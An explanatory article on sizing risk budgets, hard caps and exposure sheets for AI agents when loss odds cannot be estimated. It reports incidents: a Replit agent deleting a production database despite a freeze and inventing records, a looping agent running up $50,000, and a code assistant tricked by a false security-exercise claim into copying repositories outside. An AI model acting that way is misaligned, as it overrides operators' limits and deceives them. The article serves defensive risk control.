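# Setting risk budgets for AI agents when outcome distributions cannot be estimated

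## What a risk budget is and why agents need one

A risk budget is a limit, set in advance, on the total loss, spending or number of risky actions that an AI agent or group of agents may reach before it must stop. Companies set one for much the same reason that they cap spending on an employee's payment card. They cannot foresee every use of the card, but they can decide beforehand how much they are willing to lose. In investment management, where the term is older, a risk budget is the share of a portfolio's estimated risk that a fund allots to each of its managers. That practice starts from an estimate of how likely losses are. For AI agents, there is often no trustworthy estimate, so the limit has to work without one.

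An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. The model reads a task and picks a step, such as looking up an order. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next step, until it signals that the task is done. The agent acts through tools, which are other programs it can operate, and many of these charge for each request, or API call. According to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security business, companies mainly used AI to retrieve knowledge in 2025, and by 2026 they were deploying systems that make API calls and adjust live configurations on their own.

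### The accounting agent

Mandiant's report includes a case that gave *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) its headline and that *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retold in detail. A global financial-services provider had set an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct access to read and change the internal billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, a damaged marker for missing data, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. A clerk would have tried a few times and then asked someone, but the agent kept attempting corrections in a loop. Each attempt set off a burst of paid calls, and the agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. The loop ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved.

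That works out at a little over $3 a call and at least 250 calls a minute. No single call would have drawn a supervisor's attention. The damage came from the total, which nothing in the system was adding up and comparing with a limit. This is called a runaway, a run in which the agent keeps acting or spending without useful progress until something outside stops it. The loop described above makes runaways easy to produce because a failed tool call comes back to the model as more text, and the model picks another step.

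Churchill, whose own company runs a fleet of unattended agents, concludes that the agent needed a spending limit checked before each paid call, and a rule to stop and get a person when a tool fails. Feeding a program damaged records is a routine software test and might well have exposed the loop, though Churchill is right in the narrow sense that no amount of adversarial testing would have found it, since there was no adversary to imitate. The better argument for the limit is that it would have ended this run even if nobody at the company had thought of null values, while tests find only the faults somebody thought to try.

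### What a budget can count

An agent can cause harm through its side effects, which are the changes it makes outside its own working memory, such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a record. The operator can reverse some of these. An action is irreversible if the operator cannot undo its side effect without someone else's help, as when money has reached a stranger's bank account. The unit chosen for a risk budget determines which failures the budget will catch.

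Money is the obvious unit for a risk budget. With a $500 limit, the accounting agent would have stopped after about 150 calls, or well under a minute at an even pace. A budget can also limit model usage. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and software can count tokens as the agent uses them, without waiting for an invoice. But the token count covers only the cost of running the model. An agent can pay out a large refund in a few hundred tokens, so a tight token limit does very little to limit how much money could leave the company.

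Time is simple to measure, but a time limit works poorly against fast failures. A one-hour limit would have allowed the whole $50,000. A limit that stops the agent after three tries at any one record suits this case far better. It needs no prices, but somebody has to define what counts as the same attempt, which can be difficult when a model varies its approach slightly each time.

The remaining possibility is an action budget, which caps the number or kind of actions rather than the money spent. The operator of the accounting agent could have allowed it, say, ten changes a day to the billing databases, or none. Churchill argues for none, because the job required reading the ledger and at most proposing corrections for someone else to apply. With only a spending limit, the agent could still have disrupted transactions until the money ran out.

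Action budgets matter most where the harm has no price. Pogorelec describes a test in which Mandiant's staff falsely told a company's internal AI assistant, which managed its code, that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise. They also gave it credentials for an outside account that they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive code repositories to that account. The company had approved the site hosting the account, so nothing blocked the transfer, and a budget in dollars would have recorded almost nothing. A cap on the number of repositories sent outside the company would have caught it.

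Risk budgets work on harm that accumulates or that belongs to a recognizable kind of action, but they are the wrong tool for preventing a single harmful sentence. The data-security vendor Cohesity describes a case at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. When a customer asked Cursor's support bot about being logged out, the bot invented a policy of one device per subscription. A person corrected the answer three hours later, but by then it had spread widely and cost the company subscriptions. Because one message did the damage, no cap on messages above zero would have helped, and the company needed a check on content instead.

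### Hard caps, soft caps and instructions

A hard cap is a limit enforced outside the agent that blocks any action that would exceed it. A soft cap warns someone or asks for confirmation, and the agent or its user can exceed it. People often mistake soft caps for hard ones, which can be expensive. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a post on a Google developer forum, a student describes setting a £5 budget alert before leaving a model-training job to run for about four hours overnight. The bill was £11,550. The job did not involve an agent, but the example shows that a setting labelled "budget" may only send a notification.

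Notifications about spending also tend to arrive late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs a request within minutes, but the cost doesn't reach the billing data until a day later. A team can therefore catch runaway usage in progress by basing its alarm on the activity log instead of on spending. Amazon also offers automatic budget actions that can cut off access, but they take effect only after the budget figures next refresh. One practitioner cited by InfoQ estimated that a thief with a stolen key could spend for hours during that delay, long enough to account for a loss of $14,000. Such a cut-off is not a hard cap by the definition above, because it happens after the money has been spent.

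Many operators write limits into the agent's instructions, such as "spend no more than $500" or "leave the live database alone." Such an instruction makes the model more likely, perhaps much more likely, to stay within the limit. But it is neither a hard cap nor a soft one, because nothing blocks a violation or warns anyone about it. To obey a spending limit, the model would also have to keep an accurate running total through thousands of steps. Cohesity describes a Replit coding agent that wiped a production database and then filled the gap with 4,000 invented user records, even though its user had explicitly ordered a freeze on all changes. Cohesity has an interest in frightening stories about lost data, and one incident cannot show how often instructions fail, but it does show that an agent can do exactly what its instructions prohibit. Instructions are also vulnerable to anyone who can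 add more text for the model to read. In the Mandiant test, the testers changed the assistant's behavior with only text and a credential. A hard cap therefore has to run in separate software that the agent cannot alter.

### Risk, uncertainty and a limit that needs no probabilities

Businesses' standard methods for deciding how much risk to carry start with probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight explained why these are sometimes unavailable. He used "risk" only for cases where people can measure the chance of an outcome, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting, as an insurer counts fires among thousands of similar buildings. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and books the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where there is no group of similar cases to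 count. A manufacturer considering a large new plant may have a firm opinion of its chances, and may even state it as a percentage, but cannot base that figure on a record of similar cases.

Deep uncertainty is a later term for a situation in which the probabilities of outcomes, or the model that would produce them, are unknown or disputed. AI agents often operate under these conditions. Operators replace the underlying model and add new tools, so last year's record describes a different system, and attackers keep finding new ways to attack agents. Mandiant notes that in February 2026, researchers at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found attackers distributing malware disguised as add-on skills for the agent OpenClaw. A company could hardly have estimated the frequency of such attacks from its own 2025 losses. Some deployments do allow an estimate, and operators can test whether theirs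 does.

Two common measures show what goes wrong without a distribution, which is a list of the possible losses with a probability for each. Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss will stay at or below with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Suppose an agent can fail in only one way, a runaway that costs $50,000, and let *p* be the probability of that failure on any given run.

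- The expected loss per run is *p* × $50,000. If *p* is one in 100,000, that is 50 cents. If *p* is one in 1,000, it is $50.
- The 99% value at risk is zero if *p* is 1% or less, and $50,000 if *p* is anything above 1%.

So two engineers who disagree about *p*, with no data to settle it, can differ a hundredfold on the first measure. On the second, even a tiny disagreement can change the result by the entire loss if their guesses fall on either side of 1%. A value at risk of zero also doesn't mean that losses will be small over many runs. With *p* at 0.9%, a thousand runs would produce an average of nine runaways and $450,000 in losses, but the value at risk for each run would still be zero.

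A hard cap can limit the loss on each run to *B* dollars without using any probabilities. Before every action, software outside the agent adds the most the action could cost to the amount already lost, and blocks the action if the sum exceeds *B*. The loss on a run is then at most *B* for every value of *p*. Expected loss and value at risk cannot exceed *B* either, since no outcome does. The cap limits exposure, which is the most that could be lost through what an agent is able to do, however likely or unlikely that loss is.

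It does assume that the operator knows the most an action could lose before it happens, that the check works, and that the budget counts the loss that matters. In the accounting case, a cap on cloud charges would have limited the $50,000 but not the cost of the disrupted transactions.

Another objection is philosophical. Many statisticians and economists hold that a person can always state a degree of belief, and on that view anyone who picks *B* has implicitly done so. A cap of $500 rather than $5,000 makes sense only if the work it interrupts is worth less than the losses it prevents, and that comparison involves *p*. The objection has some force, because a cap stops good runs as well as bad ones, and nobody can say whether the trade is worthwhile without some view of how common each is. But the owner can also set an upper limit for *B* without estimating *p*, by asking what loss the business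 would survive. The owner can work that out from the business's accounts and contracts, which is much easier than estimating the chance that a language model will misread a ledger.

### A retailer with twenty refund agents

Suppose a retailer runs 20 copies of an agent that handles refund requests. Each copy can issue up to 60 refunds an hour, of up to $500 each, and a person would notice a problem within 2 hours. The retailer can lose $200,000 a year without breaching the terms of its loans. Nobody there can estimate how likely it is that a copy will start refunding people who bought nothing, or that a customer will find wording that makes all 20 do it.

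The retailer first checks whether it can estimate its refund losses. If it cannot, it works out the most the agents could pay out before someone stopped them, and decides how much of such a loss it could absorb, with or without insurance. It then chooses a rule for setting the cap and divides the total among the copies and their actions, with separate limits on repeated attempts and on actions it cannot undo. It also needs rules for stopping the agents and for refilling or raising the budget, and software outside the agents to enforce the budget and these rules.

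## Checking whether the losses can be estimated

Before giving up on probabilities, an operator should check which estimates its own records can support. Often the only evidence is a series of tests in which nothing went wrong. Such a series limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, though it does not prove the rate is zero. A short calculation called the rule of three gives the limit.

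### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, so a failure on one doesn't change the chance of failure on another. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For a thousand clean runs, that bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in those runs would be less than 5%.

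*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. In smaller samples, the rule slightly overstates the limit. For no events in 20 trials, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, gives an exact limit of 13.9%, while 3/*n* gives 15%.

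Suppose the retailer replays 1,000 old refund requests and finds no wrongful payment. The true rate of wrongful refunds could still be just under the 0.3% limit. At full speed, the retailer's 20 agents issue 1,200 refunds an hour, so that rate would mean three or four wrongful refunds an hour, costing up to $1,800.

The result also depends on what the testers counted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If an agent refunds the wrong person, the mistake may come to light only when the right person complains weeks later, and a test that ends at the payment would count that run as clean. Some published results for AI models omit the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic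 AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that 0% without a denominator may be a rounded figure and so does not establish that the count was zero. The paper examined one document per developer, so it cannot show how common this omission is.

The rule puts no limit on the size of a loss, and a clean record contains no losses from which to estimate it. After 1,000 clean runs, the expected loss could be as high as $1.50 a run if a failure costs $500, or $150 a run if it costs $50,000. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents working through network interfaces, calls for a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. It measures the size of any damage separately.

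Even the $150 could mislead an operator. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits in decision calculations as a way of being cautious can backfire. The true rate may be far below 0.3%, and an operator who treated $150 as the expected cost of a run might shut down a useful agent. The paper recommends combining the data with everything else known about the likely rate. That is good advice for surgery, where there are similar operations to consult, but for a new agent most of that additional information would be opinion.

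### Four reasons an estimate can fail

Rare, large losses can dominate the average. Suppose one run in 100 loses $100, one in 1,000 loses $1,000, one in 10,000 loses $10,000 and one in 100,000 loses $100,000. Each size of loss adds $1 to the average, so the true average is $4 a run. A test of 1,000 runs would typically include about ten of the $100 losses and one $1,000 loss, for an average of $2. About one test in ten would include a loss of $10,000 or more, and its average would be around $12 or higher.

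Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed because the probability of a loss falls so slowly as its size grows that the largest losses still matter. The operator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one $100,000 loss. If there were also a $1 million loss once in a million runs, it would raise the true average by another quarter without showing up in any test the operator could afford. It is unclear whether agent losses follow this pattern, but an agent that makes small mistakes every week and gets stuck in a loop of paid operations once a year would come close.

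*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates when testing stops being useful. If a harm occurs 1% of the time, 299 prompts without harm are enough to keep the risk of wrongly passing a model below 5%. But for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without harm will not halve the odds that the harm occurs at that rate rather than at half that rate.

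Agents also change, sometimes without the operator's knowledge. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENT-RISK* that old logs become unrepresentative after an undeclared change to a tool, the software that serves the model, or the model behind an unchanged name. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories and tool settings as they work. Strictly, the *n* in the rule of three goes back to zero after any such change. The old record is probably still worth something, but the operator has to judge how much, because the rule gives no way to calculate it.

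Attackers are a harder problem because they choose the inputs. If one phrasing in a million makes the refund agent pay a refund it shouldn't, ordinary customers may never use it, and replaying their requests would not reveal the failure. A fraudster who finds the phrasing can use it in every request and post it online for others. The failure rate on fraudsters' requests would then be close to 100%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

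Testers can also attack the system themselves, and Kaur shows that a well-chosen attack yields far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, though, and a tester rarely knows the real ones. The real percentages would also apply only to the tester's own attacks, and a fraudster may have better ones.

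Finally, test conditions differ from deployment. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous four-step task on which an agent has failed ten times at each step, starting from states testers prepared. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment while keeping its chance of completing the task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent must start over after every failure, the answer is at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one. If it keeps its progress, the same test results justify only 10. Which figure applies depends on details such as whether the agent can save files between attempts. Both figures also depend on the assumption that the agent succeeds no more often in deployment than in the test, which cannot be checked from the test results.

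### What published evaluations record

An operator with too little data of its own might try to borrow a failure rate from published tests. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incident reports and 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026, and its results are discouraging for this approach.

Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings, publications by AI developers and safety institutes, and two incident databases. Bouke also followed citations in both directions, and stopped when two rounds of queries in a row produced nothing new. To be included, an incident needed a primary source, such as the developer's own report, and an evaluation had to involve an agent acting over more than one step.

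The audit uses a model in which each attempt by an agent can end the run in approved completion, a safe stop or an action outside its permitted scope. Otherwise, the run continues. The three endings are "competing hazards" because an agent that has stopped can no longer overstep. Bouke derives a formula for limiting attempts from these hazards. To estimate the hazards and use the formula, a reader needs to know what counted as an attempt, how many the agent could make, whether it stopped deliberately or ran out of attempts, and whether anything blocked the forbidden actions it tried. Bouke coded every evaluation for these facts and for whether step-by-step records had been released.

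No evaluation published every field needed to estimate the full process. Eighty-seven recorded an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification, but only 20 of those also treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. Seventy-nine did not distinguish running out of budget from failing, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget. Only 26 released step-by-step records, and six of those released only part of them. The most complete evaluation released 840 runs but had no category for stopping. In 19 of the 22 incident reports, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had open internet access, but the reports do not state how many forbidden actions failed before one succeeded.

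The coding was not very reliable. In a sample of 30 evaluations, a second coder agreed with the first on what counted as one attempt only half the time, and Bouke wrote the questions to suit the model. But every evaluation thought to have step-by-step records was rechecked, and none would qualify even if every doubtful answer were resolved in its favor.

A published rate measured over 50 steps is evidence about how often a similar agent with similar permissions would overstep in 50 steps. But someone setting a limit wants to know what would happen at 10 steps or 500, which cannot be calculated from the published figures. Even a complete set of Bouke's fields would show only how often agents overstep, so the retailer would still have to work out what each case costs.

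### Guarantees that do not need a distribution

There is a middle ground between a full estimate and none. Some statistical methods guarantee an error rate whatever the shape of the distribution, and conformal prediction is one of them. It takes any forecast and adds a margin based on the forecast's past errors. Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, uses it to check whether an agent can afford its next model call:

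1. Fit a forecast of a call's cost in tokens, using past calls.
2. On a separate set of *m* past calls, subtract the forecast from the actual cost. The result is positive where the call overran.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable error rate δ. The margin is the error at position (*m* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 calls and δ at 5%, that is the 95th.
4. Allow the next call only if the forecast plus the margin fits within the remaining budget.

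If the forecast is 2,000 tokens and the margin is 600, the call goes ahead only when at least 2,600 tokens remain. The margin is the 95th smallest of the errors from 99 past calls. If the calls are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new calls is equally probable, then the new call's error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among and around the old errors. Only five of those places are above the 95th error, so the new error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the margin. With fewer than 19 past calls, no finite margin can guarantee a 5% error rate, and the software would have to refuse every call.

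Besanson tested the method on token counts from 11,885 real chatbot conversations. A margin calculated from a bell curve covered about 92% of calls instead of the intended 95%, while the conformal margin stayed within half a percentage point of its target. When Besanson calibrated on short conversations and then switched to long ones, coverage rose to 98.8%, above the target of 90%. That error was safe, but it would have blocked work that fit the budget, and a different shift could have pushed coverage below the target. Coverage returned to 90% with a version that adjusts its margin after each result.

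The upper bound did much worse in a simulated attack. Prompts written to produce answers eight times the usual length passed the check every time, and the calls cost 3.8 times the supposed bound. Even without attackers, the 5% limit on overruns is an average over all calls. If one call in ten is of an unusual kind, half of those could overrun without breaking the guarantee, which also doesn't limit the size of each overrun.

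Errors also accumulate, so a 5% chance of an overrun per call could produce 50 overruns on average over 1,000 calls. Alpha-spending limits this by dividing a fixed total allowance for error, called alpha, over the steps. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives the example of a 10% allowance over three steps, or about 3.3% each. The chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the total limit holds even if the failures are related. Dividing the allowance requires a wider margin at every step and leaves more cases for people to review.

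Li tested this kind of division on agents that classify network traffic in one step and identify the type of attack in the next. Both steps stayed within their stated margins 92.7% of the time on average, against a target of 90%. But when Li applied a calibrated classifier to traffic from another dataset, its sets of possible answers never included the right one, even where its single best guess was right for up to 78% of the traffic. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem.

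The allowance can also cover an open-ended series of updates, as in Lonkar's scheme for approving changes that agents make to themselves. Suppose an operator gives half of a 5% allowance to the first version, a quarter to the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first version then needs 368 runs without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1%, and the tenth needs 988. Each version needs a fresh sample, because an agent that has already learned from a test can pass it without being any safer. Lonkar has tried the scheme only in simulation.

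For a budget, all of this depends on a valid bound at every step. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proves that a hard cap can use statistical upper bounds in place of known maximum costs. The total then stays within the budget with the chosen probability, provided that the bounds on all the actions hold simultaneously with that probability. Chen notes that an agent whose choices depend on the bounds generally breaks exchangeability. For example, an agent that learns to prefer actions with low forecasts will end up choosing many whose forecasts are too low.

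Exchangeability is plausible for the token cost of routine order lookups when the model is fixed, there are plenty of recent calls, users gain nothing from a large bill, and the agent cannot see the margin. It is not plausible for refunds, because a customer can profit from an error. But a bound can be valid without statistics. If software outside the agent rejects every refund above $500, no single refund can exceed $500, whoever requests it.

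### A checklist for each kind of loss

The retailer should go through its losses one kind at a time, since the same agent can cause some that it can estimate and others that it cannot. An estimate is reasonable if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

- Has the loss happened often enough to show its usual size as well as its frequency?
- Would one unusually large case leave the average much the same?
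- Are the model, instructions and tools the same as when the records began?
- Do the people supplying the inputs have nothing to gain from a failure?
- Are failures independent, so that one fault would not affect many agents together?
- Would someone have noticed the loss if it had occurred?

A single no means that the retailer should cap the loss without relying on an estimate. Assuming that it has good records of routine work, its list would look like this:

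| Loss | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Token cost of routine requests | Estimate, with a conformal margin | Many similar calls, and nobody profits from a high bill |
| Honest mistakes, such as refunding the wrong item | Estimate, until the model or instructions change | Frequent, and never more than $500 each |
| A runaway that keeps issuing refunds | Cap | Too rare to appear in tests, and large |
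| Refunds obtained with specially crafted wording | Cap | The attacker chooses the inputs |
| A fault shared by all 20 copies | Cap | The failures are not independent |

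## Finding the largest loss the agent could cause

For the losses it cannot estimate, the retailer should make an exposure sheet, a table with a row for every tool and credential the agents hold. A credential is a password, key or login that opens another system. Each row needs four figures:

- the largest single effect, such as the biggest refund the payment software will accept
- the fastest rate at which one copy could repeat it
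- the longest time before someone would stop it
- the number of copies running

The exposure is the product of these four numbers. For one copy of the refund agent, it is $500 × 60 refunds an hour × 2 hours, or $60,000. All 20 copies could fail together because they share a model and instructions, which would bring the exposure to $1.2 million. That is six times what the retailer can lose in a year without breaching its loan terms.

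The figures should reflect what the systems permit rather than what usually happens. The average refund may be small, but a fraudster will ask for $500 every time. The rate has to come from a limit in the software, because a runaway agent can issue refunds without customer requests. The time has to cover how long it would take someone to stop the agents at the worst hour of the week. If nobody watched them between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., the 2 hours would become 14 and the total would be $8.4 million.

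Suppose the agents can also email customers and look up orders. The sheet would then begin like this:

| Tool or credential | Largest single effect | Fastest rate per copy | Time until stopped | Copies | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | $500 | 60 an hour | 2 hours | 20 | $1.2 million |
| Customer email | A promise the retailer must honor | Set by the email service | 2 hours | 20 | No clear ceiling |
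| Login to the order database | A copy of every customer's record | Once is enough | Too late | Any one | No clear ceiling |

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula banks use for loans, which multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt the bank would fail to recover and the amount owed at default. The version for agents multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning everything the action can reach. An exposure sheet leaves out the probability and counts nothing as recoverable.

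The two Federal Reserve economists also borrow a banking rule about unused credit. Banks count part of a credit line as exposure before the customer has drawn on it, because customers in trouble tend to draw. Similarly, an attacker may use a permission that the agent has never used, so unused permissions should count as exposure too. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a method for scoring agents in finance, likewise counts all the tools registered to an agent, including those it has never used.

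### Choosing which factor to cut

Halving any factor halves the exposure, so the retailer should start with whichever is easiest to reduce. If it lowered the refund limit to $250, a person would have to handle every larger refund. Running 10 copies would halve the work the agents can do at busy times. Cutting the stopping time to an hour would require closer monitoring day and night, or an automatic alarm, which might fail.

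The rate is probably the easiest factor to reduce. Sixty refunds an hour is one a minute, and few copies of the agent would sustain that while serving ordinary customers. Limiting the rate to six an hour takes a single software setting and would cut the total from $1.2 million to $120,000. Refunds would queue on unusual days, such as after a product recall, and the retailer can check its logs for the busiest hour before choosing a limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the general aim as the tightest containment in which the agent can still do its task.

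A rate limit slows a loss but doesn't stop it. At six refunds an hour, 20 copies of the agent left alone for 14 hours could still pay out $840,000. A hard cap on the total refunded would stop them whether or not anyone was watching.

### How insurers estimate a worst case

Property insurers have a similar problem when they decide how much of a building's value to put at risk, since that building has never burned. They use two figures. MyNewMarkets explains that the maximum possible loss is the destruction of the whole building and its contents. The probable maximum loss is the worst loss likely, given the building's construction and safeguards. Risk & Insurance Education Alliance's *Probable Maximum Loss (PML)* adds that this second estimate should allow for a failed sprinkler or a late alarm where such a failure seems reasonable.

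By that standard, the retailer's $1.2 million is not the maximum loss, because it depends on a person noticing within 2 hours. If nobody noticed, the agents could pay out $14.4 million a day until the account was empty. It helps to write beside each figure on the sheet which safeguard it relies on and what the figure would be without that safeguard.

Insurers have had trouble with the word "probable" in "probable maximum loss." For *Is "Probable Maximum Loss" (PML) a Useful Concept?*, McGuinness collected definitions from more than 100 underwriters over four years, and no two fully agreed. Several insurers had learned how dangerous this vagueness was from two fires in the 1960s, at an oil refinery in Lake Charles, Louisiana, and at the McCormick Place exhibition center in Chicago. McGuinness wanted insurers to give a probability with each estimate, which would make it a value at risk. They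 would calculate it from past claims on similar properties, each expressed as a percentage of the sum insured. But insurers were collecting the necessary records only for dwellings, and the retailer has no comparable records of runaways.

More data may not settle how large the loss could be. Karen Clark, who founded the catastrophe-modeling firm AIR Worldwide, told a conference in 2015 that probable maximum loss "is not a useful number" and that estimates of it are highly volatile (Artemis, *Catastrophe model gaps an opportunity for reinsurance and ILS*, 2015).

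Insurers also use a method that suits agents better. They assume that a particular disaster has happened and add up the damage. IRMI's *Defining the Characteristics of a PML Study* calls this a deterministic analysis. The analyst picks an earthquake of a given magnitude on a given fault and calculates the loss without considering how likely the earthquake is. Analysts do usually consider probability when picking the earthquake, and traditionally choose one with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Someone choosing a disaster for a refund agent has no such probability to guide them.

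Lloyd's of London applies the method to a whole market. Lloyd's is made up of syndicates, each of which insures risks with its own capital. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists 11 events, including a California earthquake, a UK flood and a cyber event, and every syndicate must estimate its loss from each. Lloyd's then monitors the total estimated loss across the market. Each syndicate must also define two scenarios of its own, to cover large losses that the other scenarios miss.

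One compulsory scenario is a pair of windstorms that strike the US Atlantic seaboard one after the other. Lloyd's guidelines for 2026 limit the loss for syndicates that have their own risk models. Before reinsurance, which is the cover that insurers buy for themselves, the loss may not exceed 80% of a syndicate's capital plus forecast profit. After reinsurance, it may not exceed 30%. A syndicate whose capital and forecast profit total $100 million could therefore lose at most $80 million to the two storms before reinsurance, and reinsurers would have to pay at least $50 million of a loss that size. A syndicate over the limit can reduce its loss by insuring fewer buildings on that coast, and nobody has to agree on the probability of the storms first. The models behind the capital figure still use probabilities, so the scenarios supplement those models.

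The retailer could write its own list of scenarios. The model's provider might release an update on a Friday evening that makes all 20 copies misread the refund policy. A fraudster might post a phrase online that tricks the agents. Or the payment service might stop confirming refunds, so that the agents issue them again. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for insurers and modeling firms to build formal scenarios for AI, each with a defined event, an estimate of the losses and an account of how they would spread. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could affect many companies at once. Trout works for a company that writes standards for insuring agents and so has an interest in the outcome, but the reliance on so few providers is a good reason to include a provider's failure on any list.

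Such lists leave out disasters that nobody imagined. The syndicates' own scenarios help only if someone at the syndicate thinks of a disaster missing from the list. The Lloyd's list is still growing. In January, a panel reviewed work on scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop", according to the association of Lloyd's underwriting businesses (LMA, 2026).

The exposure sheet is less vulnerable to this criticism because its formula does not depend on a cause. The $1.2 million covers anything that could go wrong through the refund tool within 2 hours, including faults that nobody has thought of. The sheet fails when a row is missing or a figure is wrong, so scenarios are most useful to the retailer for finding missing rows. If someone imagines a fraud that works through store credit and the sheet has no row for store credit, the retailer has found a missing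 row, however unlikely the fraud is.

### Losses without a ceiling

Some rows, most clearly leaked data, have no reliable dollar figure for the largest single effect. One export can contain every customer's record, and the cost of a leak depends on who gets the file, what they do with it, and what regulators and courts decide years later. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed sensitive customer records.

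Legal commitments are also hard to limit. An agent that can write to customers can promise them things, and the cost of keeping a promise is unrelated to the cost of sending the message. Harm to third parties is even harder to limit. An agent can damage other people's systems, for example by overwhelming them with requests, which the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia lists among the risks of agents. Trout and colleagues note that AI incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025.

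An agent could cause a loss larger than the company's net worth. Shareholders may lose no more than the company owns, but after a data leak, the people whose data leaked would bear the rest.

A money cap does not limit these losses because they occur without a payment. Financial reserves don't solve the problem either. They work for a bank because money can replace lost money, but as Nagaraj and Lee put it, "An exfiltrated dataset cannot be un-exfiltrated." They prove that, in their model, no amount of spending on detection or on undoing damage can bring irreversible harm within an acceptable limit, and only preventing the action can. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This assumption holds if a supervisor reads the logs the next morning, but not if the supervisor has to approve each export before it happens.

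The two remaining remedies are to remove the permission or to require approval. Removal is more reliable, since a person who reviews a hundred requests a day will eventually approve a bad one. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's government, also treats limits and permissions as part of an agent's design.

Removing a capability often does little to hinder an agent's work. A refund agent needs only one order at a time, so the retailer can take away its ability to export the database. If each of the 20 copies could open only one record per request and 60 per hour, together they could expose at most 2,400 records in 2 hours. The retailer would then know the largest number of customers it might have to call, even without knowing what the records were worth. It could also limit the agents' emails to a fixed message with blanks for an order number and an amount,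 and have a person approve any other email.

### How a sheet goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to list only the tools named in the agent's instructions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines an agent's reach by its effective capabilities, which include every credential it can use and every service that will act for it. If an engineer starts a coding agent from a work computer, the agent may inherit the engineer's login to the company's cloud account, although nobody listed that as a tool. In one incident Jarmak discusses, the same failure could affect both the live database and its backups, so it would have been wrong to treat deletion as reversible because backups existed.

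*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that one database login often carries broad rights both to read and to change records, so databases need particular care. It is safer to start from the credentials and list everything each one allows.

The operator can also miss a row when one tool calls another. Suppose the refund agent can pass a complaint to a second agent that issues store credit. On the refund agent's sheet, that tool looks like a way to send messages. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's permissions and remaining budget should never exceed those of the agent that called it. If that holds at every step, no agent further down the chain can exceed the limits of the agent at the top, and the operator can read the limit from the top row. But many company services run under their own logins, with rights that the calling agent lacks, so each of those services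 needs its own row.

A prepaid balance does not cap an agent's spending if it refills automatically. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case of Branden Jenkins, the head of the billing company Maxio, who gave an agent a prepaid balance for model usage. Whenever the balance reached zero, the system charged Jenkins's card another $1,000. The agent used about $1,000 of tokens over a weekend. An exposure sheet should have listed the most the agent could spend before someone checked, or the card's limit if that was lower, rather than $1,000.

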